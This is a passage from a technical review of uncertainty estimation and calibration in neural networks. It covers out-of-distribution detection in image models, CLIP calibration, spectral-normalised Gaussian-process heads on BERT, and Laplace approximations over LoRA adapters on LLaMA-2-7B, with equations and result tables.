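Pretraining helped with both the overlapping and the non-overlapping classes, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the two groups. But the improvement was larger for the overlapping classes in all seven models, and about twice as large on average, which suggests that overlap contributes. The evidence is weak because one group has only 9 classes and the other 55, and the groups also differ in difficulty.

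The kind of pretraining also mattered. Two versions of the DeiT3 transformer improved by 6 to 7 points on the overlapping classes, but on the other classes one version barely improved and the other got 2.5 points worse.

### Black, white and noisy images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also report that the threshold for one vision transformer was a confidence of 38 per cent. If the threshold was similar for the pretrained transformer in the table, that model gave wrong answers with confidence above roughly 38 per cent on more than half of the unfamiliar photographs. The lowest possible confidence with 1,000 classes is 0.1 per cent.

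The same reasoning applies to the synthetic images. With the pretrained transformer's confidence as the criterion, none of the plain black, white, grey or other single-coloured images were accepted, and at most 0.5 per cent of the images of various kinds of noise were. Its confidence on a blank image was therefore probably below about 38 per cent.

This contrasts sharply with the small networks of Hein and colleagues, which stayed above 95 per cent confidence on nearly all their scaled noise images, including some that were almost white. Brightening an ordinary photograph far beyond the permitted range and then clipping the pixels also produces a white image. Layer normalisation doesn't guarantee low confidence on such an image, so this is an empirical finding. It fits the drift towards a constant guess that Kang and colleagues observed.

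Neither a transformer nor large-scale pretraining is necessary for this. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also rejected every black, white and grey image based on its confidence, even when trained only on ImageNet-1K. On one of the other synthetic patterns, pretraining reduced the share of images that ConvNeXt accepted from 60.5 to 13.5 per cent.

Distances in feature space did worse. With the Mahalanobis distance, ConvNeXt accepted every black, white and grey image as familiar, with or without pretraining. The pretrained transformer rejected them all, but with ViM, another feature-based score, it accepted every white image. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that both scores failed several synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 models, although feature-based scores were among the best at detecting unfamiliar photographs.

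If a blank image has features close to those of ordinary photographs, a model with a Gaussian-process head may classify it with high confidence, even where the same model without that head would have had low confidence.

### Calibration on damaged photographs

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet-C. This dataset contains ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as blur and compression, at five levels of severity. The damaged photographs still have correct labels, so they can be used to test calibration.

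On clean photographs, the best recent models were both accurate and well calibrated. Within the vision transformer family, a small model had an ECE of 1.0 point and an error rate of 19.4 per cent, while a much larger one had an ECE of 1.7 points and an error rate of 11.8 per cent. Calibration error rose with the severity of the damage in most families, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than for the other families. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean photographs but better calibrated on badly damaged photographs.

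Pretraining on more data made little difference to calibration, though it did make the networks more accurate. Minderer and colleagues compared convolutional networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smaller network's ECE was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points, and the larger network's was 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36. Since neither size nor pretraining data could explain the differences between model families, Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture, but they did not isolate its effect.

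Their measurements also depend on how one computes ECE. Among the convolutional networks, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. But comparisons between families gave similar results under other measures, including NLL.

#### Underconfident models

By contrast, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer models, ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8 per cent and an ECE of 3.8 points. As the damage to the images grew more severe, the newer models' accuracy and ECE both fell.

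Minderer and colleagues had already warned against reading this smaller gap as a sign that a model becomes more reliable on unfamiliar input. Suppose a model is right on 86 per cent of clean images with an average confidence of 77 per cent, so it is underconfident by 9 points. On damaged images it is right 70 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 67 per cent, so it is underconfident by only 3 points. Its accuracy has fallen by 16 points and its confidence by only 10. The model has the usual fault of not lowering its confidence as much as its accuracy falls, but the smaller gap hides this because the model was underconfident to begin with.

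Minderer and colleagues saw the same thing in a family of convolutional networks called EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, and traced it to label smoothing. This training method moves a little of the target probability from the right class to all the others, so the model learns to be less confident in every prediction. The amount of smoothing that gave the lowest ECE depended on the level of damage. After temperature scaling, models trained without smoothing were the best calibrated at every level.

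Temperature scaling can worsen an underconfident model's calibration on damaged images, because the temperature fitted to clean images raises confidence on every image, including those where confidence was already high enough. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, it cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on clean photographs from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points on the two most severe levels of damage. A remedy that beats temperature scaling on badly damaged images may therefore have beaten a baseline that was worse than the unscaled model.

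The newer models' apparent robustness did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on four medical collections, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. When they damaged the skin images, calibration error again rose with the share of wrong answers, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. On all four collections the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues had found on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar images. If so, good calibration on damaged ImageNet photographs partly reflects their closeness to the pretraining data.

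### Image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images and their captions. One part of the model turns images into vectors, and another does the same for text. To classify an image without fine-tuning, the model compares the image's vector with the vector of each class name the user supplies. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities.

Minderer and colleagues report that CLIP, used in this way, was well calibrated on ImageNet for a model of its accuracy. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4 points and an accuracy of about 74 per cent on ten specialised datasets. The ECE ranged from 1.6 points on everyday objects to 9.1 on satellite images.

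CLIP's ability to detect unfamiliar images depends heavily on the list of class names it is given. With only the CIFAR-100 names, Fort and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.69 for detecting CIFAR-10 images, far below the scores of the fine-tuned transformers. When they added the CIFAR-10 names and scored each image by the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names, the AUROC rose to 0.95. For pictures of house numbers, adding the word "number" raised it from 0.93 to 0.997. Like the extra class of Rashid and colleagues, this method works when someone can anticipate the unfamiliar inputs, but it needs only a name and no example images.

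Many users adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a few vectors to place alongside each class name. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* that fine-tuning can widen the gap between CLIP's confidence and its accuracy, particularly on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning similarly made RoBERTa's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar text.

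The effect on ranking is less clear. On the NINCO classes absent from ImageNet-21k, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a base-size CLIP model without fine-tuning accepted 62.8 per cent of unfamiliar images. A base-size CLIP transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet accepted 65.8 per cent by its confidence. Its accuracy on familiar images was 86.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the two models used different image sizes, but fine-tuning seems to have greatly improved accuracy without improving detection.

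Lv and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no distribution over the weights. They run both the original and the fine-tuned model on an image, measure how far the logits differ, and convert the difference into a positive number that rescales the fine-tuned model's logits without changing the predicted class. This effectively gives each image its own temperature, as a Laplace approximation does when its variance differs between inputs. They report better calibration on 11 datasets with five fine-tuning methods, for classes inside and outside the fine-tuning data. Those tests compare confidence with accuracy, so they don't show how the method would treat an image that belongs to none of the listed classes.

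## Experiments with Gaussian-process heads on pretrained encoders

A last-layer Laplace approximation keeps lowering confidence far from the training data only if the features keep growing, which layer normalisation prevents. A Gaussian-process head relies instead on the distance between an input's features and the training features, so it can work with features of a fixed size. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version examined here, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), and tested it on BERT. SNGP detected requests outside a chatbot's services about as well as an ensemble of ten models. Its effect on calibration is harder to establish, partly because the plain model seems to have been fine-tuned for much longer.

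### The case for measuring distance

The argument for SNGP begins with the worst case. A model has no information about the right answer outside the domain of its training data, so suppose the right answer is always the one that costs the model most. If a classifier with 150 classes gives one class 90 per cent and divides the rest equally, its worst-case loss under NLL is 7.3. If it gives every class the same probability, the loss is 5.0 whatever the answer. Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities minimise the worst-case loss under NLL and a broad family of similar measures. The best prediction for any input is then

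$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes from the training domain and $K$ is the number of classes. To estimate $\pi(x)$, a model needs some measure of how far an input is from its training data. An ordinary output layer has none. Its logits depend on how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, so an unfamiliar input deep inside one class's region gets high confidence.

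The worst-case assumption is a strong one. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), which extends the method, acknowledges that an unfamiliar class can resemble a familiar one, as a pickup truck resembles a truck, and that unequal probabilities are then sensible. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction: a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can reasonably label a cartoon cat, but has no correct label for a rabbit. If both are equally far from the training photographs, a head that relies on distance lowers its confidence equally for both. This corrects the model's overconfidence about the rabbit but may leave it underconfident about the cartoon.

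### How the head works

The head compares two feature vectors $h$ and $h'$ with a radial kernel:

$$k(h, h') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h - h'\|^2}{2\ell}\right)$$

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between vectors grows, at a rate set by the width $\ell$. An exact Gaussian process with this kernel needs a matrix with one row and one column per training example. For 22,500 sentences that is 506 million entries, and the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of examples.

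SNGP avoids the matrix by turning each feature vector into $D$ random cosines:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{W h}{\sqrt{\ell}} + b\right)$$

The entries of $W$ come from a standard Gaussian and those of $b$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed during training. The dot product $\phi(h)^{\top}\phi(h')$ then approximates the kernel because $2\cos u \cos v = \cos(u - v) + \cos(u + v)$. The random offsets in $b$ make the second term average to zero, and the average of the first term over the Gaussian weights is exactly $k(h, h')$.

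An ordinary linear layer turns the cosines into logits, $\phi^{\top}\beta_k$ for class $k$, and gradient descent trains its weights together with the encoder, the part of the network that produces the features. During the last pass through the training data, the method also computes a covariance for the weights of each class:

$$\Sigma_k = \Bigl(I + \sum_{i} p_{i,k}(1 - p_{i,k})\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

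Here $p_{i,k}$ is the model's probability for class $k$ on training example $i$. This is a last-layer Laplace approximation with the random cosines as its features. It shrinks the logits in the same way, dividing them by $\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v_k}$ with $v_k = \phi^{\top}\Sigma_k\phi$. The 2020 version instead averaged the softmax over ten random draws of the logits, and Liu and colleagues later found that the two performed similarly.

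To see how confidence changes with distance, suppose there are two classes and 222 training examples, all of the first class and with the same features. With $\ell = 2$ and enough cosines to make the approximation exact, the fitted logit at that training point is 4. At any other point, the logit is $4k$ and the variance is $1 - 0.797k^2$, where $k$ is the kernel value between that point and the training point.

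| Distance from the training features | Kernel value | Logit | Variance | Confidence, logit alone | Confidence with the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 3.12 | 0.52 | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.89 | 81.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 60.4% | 58.8% |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 50.2% | 50.2% |

Most of the fall in confidence comes from the logit, which returns to zero because no training example is similar enough to the input. The variance lowers confidence by at most about three more points. A Laplace approximation on an ordinary output layer, by contrast, keeps the original logits and can only divide them.

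The variance would matter more if the prior allowed larger weights. Liu and colleagues control the prior's scale with a kernel amplitude, which they choose by minimising NLL on held-out familiar data. They note that the amplitude works much like a temperature. Comparing SNGP with a plain model therefore partly means comparing a model that has a fitted temperature with one that doesn't.

### Encoders that discard distance

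The head can use only the distances that the encoder preserves. Suppose a travel chatbot must distinguish "book a flight" from "cancel a flight". An encoder can do this by keeping only the verb. "Book a table" then has nearly the same features as "book a flight", and no output head can recover the difference. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network of 12 residual layers on two classes of points in a plane, then testing it on a third cluster some distance away. Ensembles and dropout, which averages predictions over random deletions of units, both assigned low uncertainty to the third cluster. With a Gaussian-process head alone, the uncertainty still depended strongly on the boundary between the two classes. It grew with distance from the training data, as in an exact Gaussian process, only when Liu and colleagues also constrained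 the hidden layers.

That constraint is spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates the norm of a layer's weight matrix and, if it exceeds a chosen bound $c$, scales the matrix down so that its norm equals $c$. With a bound of 0.95, for example, a matrix with a norm of 1.9 has all its weights halved.

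Limiting how far a layer can stretch vectors also limits how far a residual block can squeeze them. A residual block outputs $x + g(x)$. If $g$ never increases a distance by more than a factor $\alpha$ below 1, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

$$\|x + g(x) - x' - g(x')\| \;\ge\; \|x - x'\| - \|g(x) - g(x')\| \;\ge\; (1 - \alpha)\,\|x - x'\|$$

The two inputs can't end up with the same representation, but the guaranteed minimum distance between them shrinks with every block. With $\alpha = 0.5$, twelve blocks could shrink a distance to 1/4096 of its original size, and with $\alpha = 0.95$ to about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ of it. The convolutional networks in these experiments had no such guarantee, because Liu and colleagues had to raise the bound to 6 to preserve accuracy. They acknowledge that another mechanism may explain why the method works in them.

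The theorem fits transformers no better. Layer normalisation discards the scale of a vector, so a network that contains it can't preserve every distance.

Liu and colleagues applied the constraint only to BERT's pooler, a dense layer between the transformer stack and the output head, with a bound of 0.95. They found that pretrained BERT already preserved distance well, which they attributed to its training on masked words, and that further constraint could harm both accuracy and calibration.

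The pooler has no residual connection, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bounding the norm of a plain matrix prevents it from stretching distances but not from shrinking them. For example, a matrix of zeros meets the bound and maps every input to the same point. If constraining the pooler helps, it must be for another reason, possibly that smaller weights keep the pooler's outputs away from the flat ends of its activation function, where different inputs become hard to distinguish.

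The choice therefore relies on what BERT learned in pretraining. Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning RoBERTa can make different sources of text harder to tell apart while making categories of news from one source easier to tell apart. So whether an encoder keeps enough distance information depends on the kind of unfamiliar input.

### A kernel for features of fixed size

Two layer-normalised vectors with $d$ entries and an angle $\theta$ between them satisfy $\|h - h'\|^2 = 2d(1 - \cos\theta)$ if the learned gains are all 1 and the offsets 0. The kernel then depends only on the angle:

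$$k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,(1 - \cos\theta)}{\ell}\right)$$

An unfamiliar input can reach the maximum variance if its features point in a sufficiently different direction. The size of the difference needed depends on $\ell$. For BERT, Liu and colleagues used $\ell = 2$ and normalised the features before the head. BERT Base has $d = 768$, which gives the kernel values in the middle column of the table.

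| Angle between the feature vectors | Kernel, $\ell = 2$ | Kernel, $\ell = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.79 | 0.998 |
| 5° | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 10° | 0.003 | 0.94 |
| 60° | 0 (rounded) | 0.15 |
| 90° | 0 (rounded) | 0.02 |

With the narrow kernel, a new sentence whose features are 10 degrees from those of every training sentence is as unfamiliar to the head as a string of random characters, even if it asks for a familiar service. With the wide kernel, a difference of 10 degrees would have little effect on the head's output, so the head could fail to detect an unfamiliar request that resembles a familiar one.

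Training can correct a poor choice of width, because the normalisation before the head can include learned gains. Gains of 0.1 would shrink every squared distance by a factor of 100, turning a width of 2 into an effective width of 200. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to the width. But training adjusts the effective width using only the fine-tuning data, so nothing ensures that it suits inputs from elsewhere.

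The random cosines also limit SNGP, because they only approximate the exact kernel's return to equal probabilities far from the data. With $D = 2{,}048$, the number used for BERT, the approximate similarity of two distant inputs is typically about 0.02 above or below zero, where the exact kernel gives zero. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the approximation produced small ripples far from the data where the exact process was flat. The cosines also have only $D$ independent directions, so if the training data provide plenty of information about all of them, the variance is low for every input, however far away.

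### Out-of-scope requests to a chatbot

The BERT experiment used CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services. Liu and colleagues describe it as having 150 training sentences for each service and 1,500 requests that fit none of the services. They fine-tuned BERT Base only on sentences that fit a service, then tested whether its uncertainty distinguished requests that fit a service from those that didn't. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Latency is the time needed to process one sentence.

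| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC, out-of-scope | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.5% | 2.4 | 0.897 | 10.4 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 3.7 | 0.922 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian-process head only | 95.9% | 7.5 | 0.941 | 18.9 |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6% | 1.4 | 0.969 | 17.4 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 96.1% | 2.1 | 0.938 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of ten models | 97.5% | 1.3 | 0.964 | 84.5 |

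With plain BERT, a random out-of-scope request looks more familiar than a random in-scope one about 10 per cent of the time. SNGP reduces this to 3 per cent without losing accuracy. The ensemble separates the two kinds of request equally well, within the reported margins, and is about one point more accurate than SNGP, but it takes nearly five times as long.

SNGP took 67 per cent longer than plain BERT. The version with only spectral normalisation was just as slow, so the Gaussian-process head may not be the reason. Spectral normalisation is applied during training and needn't add computation afterwards, so the timings probably reflect the software as much as the method.

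The only unfamiliar inputs in the test are out-of-scope requests, which are still short English requests to a chatbot. They resemble the news categories in Uppaal and colleagues' study more than text from a different source, and they are probably well within BERT's pretraining distribution. The experiment shows that the head can help with inputs just outside the fine-tuning data. It didn't include long documents, other languages or random characters, so it doesn't show whether confidence falls further as inputs become stranger.

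### How much did the head contribute?

The Gaussian-process head alone improved the AUROC but raised the ECE from 2.4 to 7.5 points. Spectral normalisation alone also improved the AUROC and worsened the ECE, and only the combination improved both. If the components work only together, a user who adds a Gaussian-process head to a pretrained encoder without spectral normalisation could make its probabilities less reliable.

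Later image experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. The 2020 and 2022 papers both tested the components on a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network without large-scale pretraining. The table gives the ECE on familiar images in percentage points.

| Training data, paper | Plain network | Gaussian-process head only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2020 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2022 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
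| CIFAR-100, 2020 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 2022 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The head needed spectral normalisation to achieve most of its benefit in the 2020 paper, but achieved nearly all of it alone in the 2022 paper. Among other changes, the later paper describes fitting the kernel amplitude to held-out data, which could correct a head that makes probabilities too high or too low overall. The BERT results are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from one experiment. The poor calibration of BERT with the head alone may therefore reflect the earlier set-up rather than a general fault in such heads.

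The training schedules are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues trained SNGP on BERT for 40 passes through the training data at a learning rate of 0.00005. They give 150 passes and a rate of 0.0001 for the original BERT model, and the plain baseline may have followed that schedule. Chen and colleagues found that confidence keeps rising during fine-tuning after accuracy has levelled off, so shorter training alone could have improved SNGP's calibration. It could also have preserved more of the pretrained distance information, which would have improved the ranking. A fair test would train plain BERT on the same schedule as SNGP.

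The BERT experiment also didn't compare SNGP with temperature scaling. Plain BERT's ECE was only 2.4 points, one point higher than SNGP's, and temperature scaling might have removed much of that gap by fitting a single number. With 150 classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, but it is less likely to have produced the rise in AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969.

Two of the measures, ECE and NLL, are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues computed ECE on in-scope and out-of-scope requests together, but an out-of-scope request has no right answer among the 150 services, and it is unclear how such requests entered the calculation. The NLL figures, 3.56 for plain BERT and 1.22 for SNGP, are also puzzling. If plain BERT got 96.5 per cent of requests right and all its loss came from the rest, the average loss on an error would be about 100, which corresponds to a probability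 of $e^{-100}$ for the right answer. The figures probably include out-of-scope requests in some way, so they don't show how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy on answerable ones.

The choice of uncertainty score matters as well. In their image tests, Liu and colleagues ranked inputs by a score that uses the size of the logits $z_k$:

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of (3, 1, 0) and (8, 6, 5) give the same confidence, 84.4 per cent, but scores of 0.11 and 0.0008. Inputs with the same confidence can therefore differ greatly in uncertainty under this score. In the 2022 experiments, SNGP trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.960 for detecting house numbers with confidence, and Liu and colleagues report 0.984 with the logit-based score.

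### Other encoders

The head helped little when unfamiliar inputs closely resembled the training data. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.799 to 0.846, but raised it for CIFAR-10 images only from 0.795 to 0.798. Fort and colleagues reached 0.92 on CIFAR-10 images with the ordinary confidence of a pretrained vision transformer. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in architecture and accuracy, but a better encoder appears to have helped far more than the head, which couldn't use distinctions missing from the weaker network's features.

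*Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection* (Muñoz, Huertas-García and colleagues, 2024) tests SNGP on more recent language models. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as a shop's claim that only two items are left. The study compares SNGP with an ordinary head and a Bayesian head, which has a distribution over its weights, on 2,356 short texts from websites, half of them dark patterns. The encoders include BERT Large, compressed versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

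The study reports that the uncertainty methods maintained performance and helped identify difficult examples, and that energy use did not always increase. This suggests that such heads are practical on larger encoders. But the study compared performance, variation in certainty and environmental impact, and it trained and tested the models on one kind of text, so it provides little evidence about overconfidence on other kinds of text.

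In 2022, Tran and colleagues put Gaussian-process heads on pretrained ViT and T5 models in a system called Plex. Plex also uses an efficient form of ensembling, so its overall performance alone doesn't isolate the head's contribution.

As Fortuin and colleagues point out, SNGP doesn't represent uncertainty about the network's own parameters. It treats the encoder's features as fixed, even though another training run might have produced different ones. Ensembling addresses this by averaging over several encoders. In the chatbot experiment on BERT, Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of SNGP models improved accuracy from 96.6 to 97.4 per cent and reduced ECE from 1.4 to 0.9 points, compared with a single SNGP. The ranking of out-of-scope requests hardly changed, with AUROC rising from 0.969 to 0.973.

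## Experiments with Laplace approximations over low-rank adapters

Yang and colleagues put a Gaussian over weights inside the transformer instead of adding a new output head. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the Laplace approximation to a low-rank adapter after ordinary fine-tuning. They tested it mainly on LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. Laplace-LoRA removed most of the model's overconfidence on questions like those in the fine-tuning data, but much remained on questions about other subjects.

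### From a trained adapter to a Gaussian

Yang and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the queries, the values and the output layer, about 6 million weights, to maximise the probability of the letter of the correct answer. They then computed a Gaussian around the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, a step that requires the training data.

Exact second derivatives can be negative in some directions, and the Gaussian would then have no valid covariance. Yang and colleagues therefore measure curvature with the Fisher information, which is never negative:

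$$F = \sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n)}\Bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n)^{\top}\Bigr], \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The average is over the model's own answer probabilities for training question $x_n$. The prior precision $\lambda$ is the inverse of the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$.

When a question has two possible answers, its contribution to $F$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This factor falls from 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ to about 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. Other things being equal, an adapter that assigns probabilities near 1 to its training answers has little curvature and a wide Gaussian, so the method tends to soften the predictions of overfitted adapters the most.

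A Laplace approximation assumes that $\hat\theta$ is the peak of the posterior, which is not quite true here because the training used no penalty on large weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for Bayesian adapters on models that handle both images and text, therefore calls the starting point of the approximation a maximum-likelihood estimate.

#### Storing the curvature

For 6 million weights, $F$ has 36 trillion entries. The Kronecker-factored approximation makes it manageable by treating each linear layer separately. If a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix, and $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weights is $g a^{\top}$. The layer's block of the Fisher information is then approximately

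$$F_\ell \approx R_\ell \otimes G_\ell$$

where $R_\ell$ summarises the products $aa^{\top}$ over the training data and $G_\ell$ summarises the products $gg^{\top}$. The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of one matrix multiplies a full copy of the other. The approximation ignores correlations between layers, and between inputs and gradients within a layer.

Laplace-LoRA treats the adapter's two matrices, $A$ and $B$, as separate linear layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, $A$ maps 4,096 inputs to 8 outputs, so it has 32,768 weights, and its exact block of $F$ would have over a billion entries. The two factors that approximate this block are much smaller, at 4,096 by 4,096 and 8 by 8. But the larger factor still has 16.8 million entries, as many as the frozen weight matrix, so storing it would cancel the memory advantage of using an adapter.

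Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the large factor by a matrix of rank 10, without ever building the full matrix. The algorithm keeps a table of ten columns, appends each new input or gradient vector as an eleventh, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the ten strongest directions in the result. Each factor then takes 40,960 numbers to store.

Keeping only ten directions discards the curvature in the others, so the Gaussian retains its full prior variance there. This increases the uncertainty for any question that activates the discarded directions. Familiar questions can activate them as well as unfamiliar ones, because ten directions rarely capture all the variation in the training data.

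#### Choosing the prior precision

A small $\lambda$ makes the Gaussian wide and the predictions cautious. Yang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by maximising the model evidence, the probability of the training answers averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation gives

$$\log p(y \mid X) \approx \log p(y \mid X, \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log\det\Bigl(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}F\Bigr)$$

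The first term doesn't depend on $\lambda$. The second falls as $\lambda$ rises, because a narrow prior makes the trained weights improbable, and the third falls as $\lambda$ shrinks, because a broad prior spreads probability over many weights that fit the data badly. For a single weight with a fitted value of 2 and a curvature of 0.8, the sum of the terms is highest at $\lambda = 0.2$, which gives the weight a posterior variance of $1/(0.8 + 0.2) = 1$.

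Unlike temperature scaling, this needs no held-out examples, which is useful when someone has only a few hundred labelled questions.

### From logit variance to a softer probability

To make a prediction, Laplace-LoRA replaces the network with a linear approximation around the fitted weights:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The matrix $J$ has one row per answer and one column per adapter weight, and records how much each logit changes when each weight changes. Since $\theta$ is Gaussian, the logits are too, with mean $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ and covariance

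$$\Lambda = J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$$

The method draws random logits from this distribution, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the resulting probabilities.

Suppose a question has two answers with logits of 4 and 0, each with a variance of 5, and that the covariance between the logits is 1. The point estimate gives the first answer a probability of 98.2 per cent. The gap between the logits has a mean of 4 and a variance of 5 + 5 − 2 × 1 = 8. The first answer's logit is much higher in most draws, but it is lower than the second's in about 8 per cent of them. Averaging over the draws reduces the first answer's probability to 88.4 per cent, which lowers the loss from 4.0 to 2.2 if that answer is wrong.

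The covariance matters as much as the variances. The table uses the standard formula from the two-class ReLU case, which gives 87.7 per cent in this example instead of 88.4.

| Covariance of the two logits | Variance of the gap | Confidence | Confidence if the covariance is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 87.7% | 91.1% |
| −3 | 16 | 81.5% | 91.1% |

In the last column, each logit is divided by a factor based only on its own variance, as in a common shortcut for problems with several classes. Yang and colleagues compared this shortcut with sampling on LLaMA-2-7B and found that sampling from the full covariance gave the highest accuracy and among the lowest losses.

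### Six question sets without held-out data

The main experiment used six sets of training questions, each with fewer than 10,000 examples. Winogrande contains sentences with a blank to fill from two options, ARC and OpenBookQA contain four-option science questions, and BoolQ contains true-or-false questions about a passage. Yang and colleagues evaluated every model after 5,000 training steps of four questions each. The table gives ECE in percentage points. The number of passes through the training data is calculated from the size of each set.

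| Question set | Passes | Point estimate | Ensemble of three adapters | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 31 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 22.8 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18 | 31.0 | 21.9 | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 9 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Winogrande-medium | 8 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 22.6 | 7.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 16.1 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

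Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the point estimate's, so the improvement is in the predicted probabilities. The improvement was smallest on BoolQ, where the untreated model's ECE was only 4 points and averaging the last three checkpoints of one training run reduced it to 1.2.

The untreated model was most overconfident on the datasets it had seen most often, which fits the effect of long fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues observed. Stopping fine-tuning earlier would presumably have reduced the overconfidence, but Yang and colleagues report that Laplace-LoRA would still have helped substantially at the step with the highest test accuracy.

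ECE can be low for a model that assigns the same confidence to every prediction, so NLL is the better check. The last column below is calculated for a hypothetical model that always assigns its chosen answer a probability equal to its overall accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other answers.

| Question set | Point estimate | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace-LoRA | Same confidence for every answer |
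|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Winogrande-medium | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

On Winogrande-small, the untreated model answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly but had a loss of 3.15, whereas giving both options 50 per cent every time would have produced a loss of only 0.69. Laplace-LoRA reduced the loss to 0.60, barely below the constant-confidence model's 0.63, and on Winogrande-medium its loss was higher than that model's. On those two datasets, nearly all the benefit came from lowering confidence overall. On the other four, the treated model's probabilities also helped distinguish which answers were more likely to be right, although the untreated model's ranking may already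 have contained much of that information.

#### Less consistent results

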